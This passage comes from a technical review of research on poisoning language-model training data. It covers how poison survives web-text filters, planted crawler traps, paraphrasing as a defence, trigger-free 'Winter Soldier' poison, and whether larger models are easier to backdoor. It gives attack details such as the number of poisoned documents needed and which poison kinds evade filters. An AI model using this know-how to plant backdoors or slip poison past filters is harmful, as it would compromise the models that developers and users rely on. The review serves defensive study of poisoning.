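Most of this prose is written like technical documentation, and the filters removed it mainly for that style. They removed genuine documentation at about the same rate or a higher one, so a low survival rate is poor evidence that a filter detects poison.

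The researchers also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, each alongside a clean version of the same data. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. None of the three attacks used the suites' gibberish poison. The 2024 suite's paper says a perplexity filter might catch gibberish, but the published web-text pipelines in this test don't include one.

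Asking a language model to check for errors may not help much yet. Six models applied the same criteria as the human reviewers, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends also checking where text comes from, for instance by watching for sites that people openly describe as sources of poison.

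Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately from the rest of a page so that developers can drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. The team tested neither measure.

### Planted text in real collections

Some deliberately bad text has already reached Common Crawl. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports 564 different documents in the January to June 2026 archives from three sites running tools that produce such text. Only 14 came from the service that writes faulty prose and code. The rest came from traps that waste crawlers' time with endless pages of generated nonsense.

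The researchers then searched FineWeb, which Hu and colleagues used for their suite. They looked at two crawls from 2025 that had captured 36 pages from one of the traps, and found one of those pages in the released data. About 3% of the trap's archived pages survived their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which predicts roughly one page. A single page is weak confirmation, but it suggests that simulated filtering can give realistic estimates.

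However, the developers of the tools run all three sites, so the finding shows that crawlers collect what a site's owner publishes, not whether they collect comments left by strangers. The page in FineWeb was also nonsense text and contained no known trigger, and the researchers did not train a model on the material.

Languages with little text online may be more exposed. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 22 of 35 other Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2% of articles poisonable and a maximum of 25.3%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that openly published news articles from state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. These articles are not covert poison, but an attacker would likewise need much less text to reach a given share of a small collection.

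### Rewriting pages with a language model

Developers sometimes have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve their quality. Graf and colleagues tested how paraphrasing affects the four kinds of poison from the 2024 suite. They planted each kind in at least 250 pages that had passed all the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

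| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | the trigger and the garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating a prompt | the exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | the trigger | 6.7% |
| Biased belief | the claim that one product or company is better | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing usually disables poison that depends on exact strings. In the jailbreak documents, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of cases, but usually without the trigger. About two thirds of the planted claims survived, because a claim can be reworded without changing its meaning.

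Rewriting therefore removes nearly all of the gibberish poison, which withstood post-training best in the suites. It is least effective against planted beliefs, which lost most of their strength during SFT in Graf and colleagues' larger models. But a developer who also trains on the original pages would lose much of this protection. Nobody has tested rewriting on the declarations that Hu and colleagues used against agents. Those are ordinary prose but contain a command that has to survive word for word.

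### Poison that never contains its target

The poison in the five suites contains the behaviour or claim that it teaches, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) designed poison that leaves out what it teaches. Its purpose is to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and plants texts that contain neither sequence but still teach the model to answer the prompt with the response.

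The researchers took a trained model and calculated the gradient for the secret sequence, or the direction in which training on that sequence would move the model's parameters. They used an optimization program to find other texts that would move the parameters in nearly the same direction, then trained new models from scratch with these texts scattered through the data.

The models with 135M and 360M parameters were each trained on 5 billion tokens, and the 1.4B model was trained on 10 billion. Usually 0.003% of the tokens were poisoned, or 150,000 for each of the two smaller models and 300,000 for the largest.

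To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that never trained on the dataset has a 20/49,136 chance, or about 1 in 2,500, of passing for each token. The probability of passing for all five tokens of a response by luck is about 10<sup>−17</sup>. With four secrets, the probability of getting the 1.4B model's result by chance was about 10<sup>−55</sup>. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

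A tiny probability doesn't mean that a model reliably writes the secret response. In one comparison, the correct token was among the model's top 20 predictions in 20% of cases for the 135M model, 80% for the 360M model and 100% for the 1.4B model. Such rankings are enough to prove where the data went, but an attacker would usually need the model to produce the response itself.

The percentages stayed the same after further training on a billion clean tokens. That text came from the same kind of source as the pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the secrets would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

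The amount of poison again seemed to matter more than its share of the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues kept the poison at about 150,000 tokens while training the 360M model on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, and top-20 accuracy was 25%, 25% and 20%, respectively. The 25% at 5 billion tokens is far below the 80% from the other comparison at the same size and dose, so results may vary greatly between secrets or runs.

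Removing every document with a known trigger or planted response would not remove this poison. Blocking the model from repeating passages of its training data wouldn't help either, since the secret response isn't in that data. But the optimized texts are a jumble of words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. Planted beliefs read well enough to pass such a classifier, but they state their claims openly. The researchers did not try to make their poison read naturally, so it is unknown whether a text can both hide its target and pass a quality filter.

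## Whether larger models are easier to poison

The largest model in *Winter Soldier* learned the secret responses far better than the smallest. Results from the main suites differ on whether this is a general rule. Souly and colleagues found that size made almost no difference, Hu and colleagues found that backdoors got much stronger with size, and Graf and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference from larger models.

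Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "easier to poison", which can refer to how many documents it takes to plant a behaviour, how strong the behaviour is at a given dose, or how much of it survives post-training. A larger model could be more vulnerable in one of these respects and less in another. The teams also kept different things fixed as they scaled up their models.

| Suite | Same at every size | What happens as size increases | When the team measured it |
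|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | poison count, tokens per parameter | no clear change in the number of documents needed | during and after pretraining |
| Zhang and colleagues | clean text, poison count, poison rate | models leak more of a private prompt; no clear trend for other behaviours | after SFT and DPO |
| Hu and colleagues | clean text, poison count, poison rate | agents produce the planted command far more often | after every stage |
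| Graf and colleagues | poison rate, tokens per parameter | about the same bias before SFT at the highest rate, less bias after it | before and after SFT |

Halder and colleagues used the fifth suite to measure the loss of general quality. This loss also depends on model size, and the effect of size changes during training.

### How many documents it takes

Only Souly and colleagues varied the poison count at several sizes with repeated runs. To see what their flat result implies, let *T* be the number of documents needed, *D* the number of training tokens and *N* the number of parameters, and suppose that

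*T* ∝ *D*<sup>*b*</sup> / *N*<sup>*c*</sup>.

The exponent *b* measures how much clean text protects a model, and *c* measures how much increasing the model's size helps the attacker. If the attack needs a fixed share of the data, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.

In the main comparison, *D* grew in proportion to *N*, so the flat result shows only that *b* and *c* are about equal. The runs with half and double the token budget isolate *b*. In those runs, 250 documents were still enough and 100 were not, so a fourfold increase in clean text raised *T* by less than a factor of 2.5. This means *b* is less than ln 2.5 / ln 4, or about 0.66. It is probably much lower, since the 600M models began to respond after similar numbers of poisoned documents at all three budgets. If *b* is close to zero, *c* must be too, and a model's size has little or no effect on its vulnerability to the gibberish backdoor.

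Hu and colleagues' side experiment with fixed document counts is the nearest equivalent for agents. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the finished agents scored 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. These are single runs, so chance is a likelier explanation than only the middle size being vulnerable.

### How strong the behaviour is at a given dose

Hu and colleagues' steep trend comes from their main runs, in which every model trained on the same 100 million poisoned tokens. With declarations and the ordinary trigger, all three finished 4B agents scored higher than all six smaller ones. If size made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 84 times. The evidence is weaker for the rare trigger, where the lowest 4B score (3.8%) was just above the highest 0.6B score (3.6%) and the 1.7B scores overlapped with both.

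The team writes that success rises with size in every configuration, which overstates the result. Right after pretraining, the 1.7B models did worse than the 0.6B models with the ordinary trigger, and demonstrations with the rare trigger did almost nothing at any size. The team also sees no sign of the rise levelling off, but a Pass@32 of 92.7% can't go much higher. Only the rare-trigger and single-attempt rates are low enough to show whether the rise continues.

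Model size was also confounded with the number of tokens per parameter, which fell from about 167 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. A small model trained for that long may have much less capacity left for a rare association than a large, lightly trained one. If so, spare capacity would explain the trend, and a 4B model with 167 tokens per parameter might be no easier to poison than the 0.6B one. The runs with 50,000 documents kept the ratio at about 25 and showed no steady rise, which fits this explanation, but the results are too noisy to support it much.

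Zhang and colleagues' suite has the same problem, with the ratio falling from 166 to 14. They suggest that larger models leaked more of the private prompt because larger models pick up malicious patterns more readily in pretraining. But the score measures how much of the prompt reappears, which also depends on how well a model can repeat long text. A small model could learn the backdoor and still score badly because it starts making errors partway through the prompt.

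The other behaviours in that suite were poor tests of whether larger models are easier to poison. At the higher doses, the gibberish backdoor worked on nearly every prompt, so it could hardly work more often in larger models. The jailbreak backdoor didn't work at any model size.

#### Twenty times the poison for the same bias

At the 0.1% poisoning rate, Graf and colleagues' 65M model trained on 2.6 million poisoned tokens and their 1.3B model on 52 million. Yet before SFT, the poison had raised the two models' preference for the attacker's brand by almost the same amount, 18.6 and 19.0 percentage points respectively.

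This could mean either that the larger model was twenty times as resistant or that 2.6 million tokens were already enough for the full effect. The lower rates favour the second explanation, because at those rates the bias does grow with model size. At 0.001%, it rose from 3.0 points in the 65M model to 11.2 in the 1.3B model.

The next table compares models of different sizes that trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens. In each row, the larger model's poison rate was about a tenth of the smaller model's.

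| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 284,000 | 65M: 9.5 points | 709M: 11.1 points |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 150M: 16.0 points | 1.3B: 11.2 points |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65M: 18.6 points | 709M: 17.6 points |
| 5.2 to 6.0 million | 150M: 20.1 points | 1.3B: 18.7 points |

The number of poisoned tokens predicts the bias fairly well, whatever the model's size. Only the second row shows a sizeable gap, where the larger model was less biased. From about 2.6 million poisoned tokens upwards, the effect stays between roughly 18 and 21 points in all five sizes. Each brand pair had only 40 short texts, so further poison mostly repeated them.

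The suite's results therefore agree with the near-constant count more than they first seem to, but differ in showing no threshold. Even 26,000 poisoned tokens moved the 65M model by three points, and each tenfold increase moved it further.

There is a threshold dose only if one chooses a cut-off for the bias, such as 10 points. With that cut-off, interpolating between the tested doses on a logarithmic scale gives thresholds of about 300,000 poisoned tokens for the 65M model, 180,000 for the 150M model and 270,000 for the 260M model. The threshold for the 709M model is below 284,000. If the attack required a fixed share of the data, the 260M model would need four times as many poisoned tokens as the 65M model.

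The contrast with gibberish may come partly from the measurements. Graf and colleagues compared probabilities, which can reveal even a small change. Souly and colleagues sampled text, where gibberish shows up only once it is likely enough to compete with an ordinary continuation. A model could therefore learn both behaviours gradually but seem to learn gibberish suddenly. Tracking the probability of gibberish after the trigger, including in the models trained with 100 poisoned documents, would show whether it had been rising all along.

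### How much survives post-training

In Graf and colleagues' suite, SFT removed more of the planted preference from the larger models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in their finished agents, and the sleeper agents study also found that backdoors persisted more in larger models.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training. Their data can't rule out that larger models instead learn the association better in pretraining, because most models hardly showed the backdoor until SFT had taught them the agent's format. Nearly all of the gap between sizes was already there after SFT, and size made little difference to how much of the backdoor survived from then on. With the ordinary trigger, the average success rate fell by 8% of its value in the 0.6B models and 7% in the 1.7B models, and stayed about the same in the 4B models.

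Graf and colleagues' comparison measures survival more directly, but it may exaggerate the effect of size. They used the same SFT recipe and learning rate for all five models. Developers often choose lower learning rates for larger models, so this recipe may have changed the larger models more than a developer's own recipe would. The switch to a chatbot's format could also have hidden some of the preference, and nobody has checked whether it hides more in larger models.

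Both trends could still be real. If larger models need fewer examples to learn, they would learn faster from clean post-training data as well as from poison. Ordinary conversations teach a model how to answer questions, which is close to what the brand test measures. They are unlikely to contain the file paths that trigger the agents' backdoor, so a larger model's faster learning would do little to remove it. The two suites also overlap very little in model size, covering 65M to 1.3B and 0.6B to 4B parameters.

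### Evidence from fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that larger models are more susceptible comes from fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 open models from eight series, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. All had already gone through safety training.

The team trained each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. One of the three kinds of poison was a backdoor, insecure code that appeared only when the prompt stated a particular year. The other two were helpful answers to harmful requests and hostile answers to questions about a politician.

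A language model then graded the answers from 0 to 1. For harmful requests, for example, the grade depended on whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. The team's main measure, the "learned overall score", is the grade after fine-tuning minus the grade before it.

The team estimated the effect of size with a regression that allows for differences between model series and between poison rates. The table shows the slopes after five passes, converted into the change for a model ten times as large. This conversion assumes the regression uses natural logarithms. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect.

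| Poison | Change in score for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | +0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about a politician | +0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in one year | +0.06 | 0.129 |

The trend is clearest for harmful requests and weakest for the backdoor, which is the behaviour most like those in the pretraining suites. Bowen and colleagues call the backdoor result suggestive but inconclusive.

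In one series, Gemma 2, larger models instead learned less from the poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend toward larger models learning more is significant for all three kinds of poison after five passes. But removing the series that most contradicts a trend will tend to strengthen it, so the result for all eight series is safer to use. The team notes that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the exception may be due more to that model than to any robustness in the larger ones.

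The scoring may also favour larger models. A safety-trained model that refuses a harmful request gets a grade near zero regardless of its ability, so subtracting the initial grade doesn't correct for ability. Once poisoning has removed the refusals, a larger model can write a more convincing answer and earn a higher grade, even if it complies no more often than a smaller one.

Earlier fine-tuning results were mixed. Bowen and colleagues recount that Wan and colleagues trained models with 770M, 3B and 11B parameters to classify negative text as positive. The 770M model made this error 40% of the time, and the two larger models almost always made it. But when the poison was meant to make the models produce useless output, the 11B model was the least affected.

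#### Why this may not carry over to pretraining

In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, a 72B model has already learned far more than a 1.5B model before it trains on the first poisoned example, which may be why it learns faster. Models in the pretraining suites all start from random parameters, so the larger ones don't begin with this advantage.

Another difference is that the poison for harmful requests had to undo safety training rather than add a new behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply lose their safety training more easily, and they propose checking whether size matters less for harmless behaviours.

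Bowen and colleagues also used much more concentrated doses. Their lowest dose made up 0.5% of the examples, and their models trained on each poisoned example five times. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up at most 0.0035% of the training tokens for their compute-optimal models. Bowen and colleagues found no sign that the effect of model size depends on the poison rate, but they didn't test rates below 0.5%. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, with the original ones frozen and compressed.

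Fine-tuning finished models does not avoid the problem of unequal training either. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models on about the same amount of text, so the smaller one had almost nine times as many tokens per parameter. If spare capacity helps a model learn poison, the larger model's spare capacity could produce the same trend here.

Souly and colleagues argue that their flat result is consistent with Bowen and colleagues' trend. The same number of documents was enough to poison their larger models, even though those models trained on more clean text. If clean text weakens the poison even slightly, larger size must help the attacker. In the formula above, a positive *b* requires a positive *c*. The reasoning is sound, but clean text had so little effect in their own runs that the implied effect of size could also be negligible.

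### From 13B to current models

The companies behind the strongest models don't usually publish how much text they train on. Alibaba does for some of its open models. It trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, according to its 2025 technical report. In that much text, Souly and colleagues' 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up about one token in 86 million. The share in their 13B models was about 140 times higher.

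Suppose a developer trained a 13B model on that much text. The number of poisoned documents needed would then depend on *b* alone, because only the data has grown:

| Assumption about clean text | *b* | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| It offers no protection | 0 | 250 |
| It offers as much as the half- and double-budget runs allow | 0.66 | about 6,500 |
| The attack needs a fixed share of the data | 1 | about 35,000 |

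The smaller limit of 0.3 doesn't apply here because it came from comparing the compute-optimal 600M and 13B models. The larger model was also trained on more data, so any extra vulnerability from its size could have hidden some of the protection from clean text. The best guess is still near the top of the table, but this calculation extrapolates from a fourfold range of clean text to a 140-fold one.

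It also assumes that a model retains the effect of one poisoned document until it reaches the next. With 250 documents in 36 trillion tokens, the average gap would be 144 billion tokens, slightly more than the suite's 7B models were trained on in total. None of the poisoning suites includes gaps anywhere near this long.

The training recipe would also have to resemble the suite's. Developers often train large models with bigger batches, so each poisoned document contributes a smaller share of the update, and they may use selected text for the last part of pretraining.

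Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable to agent backdoors as their 4B models. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, their main dose of about 500,000 would still be enough, though it would make up only 0.0003% of a training set of 36 trillion tokens. If success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would need about 180 million documents of the same length. The paper's main runs can't distinguish these cases, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

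### An experiment that would separate the factors

A suite designed for this question would vary size and tokens per parameter independently. For example, it could include models with 300M, 1B and 3B parameters, each trained at 20, 100 and 500 tokens per parameter. Comparing sizes at the same ratio would show whether Hu and colleagues' trend comes from size. If spare capacity explains the trend, it should mostly disappear at a fixed ratio, and models of a given size should become harder to poison as the ratio rises.

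Testing each poison count in a separate model would take a lot of compute. But the doses are so small that one model could be trained with several planted behaviours, each with its own count and, where needed, its own trigger. These should include gibberish, a fixed command and a brand preference, since the existing suites' results differ partly because different behaviours were tested. Training a few models with only one planted behaviour each would show whether the behaviours interfere with one another when combined.

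The suite would have 36 models, with three seeds and one clean twin for each of the nine combinations. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining them would take about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than Zhang and colleagues used for their whole project. Researchers could then estimate *b* and *c* separately for each behaviour.

Post-training takes little enough compute that the team could repeat it from the same pretrained models. One branch could use the same SFT recipe at every size, as Graf and colleagues did, and another could tune the learning rate to each model. Further branches could add DPO or turn the models into agents. The team would need to test each behaviour before and after post-training, in both the poison's format and the chatbot's, to avoid mistaking the effect of a format change for forgetting.

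The largest model would still be much smaller than a commercial one. To test commercial scale directly, a developer would have to plant harmless backdoors in its own training run, as Zhang and colleagues have proposed. The developer would need to try several fixed numbers of poisoned examples as well as several poisoning rates.
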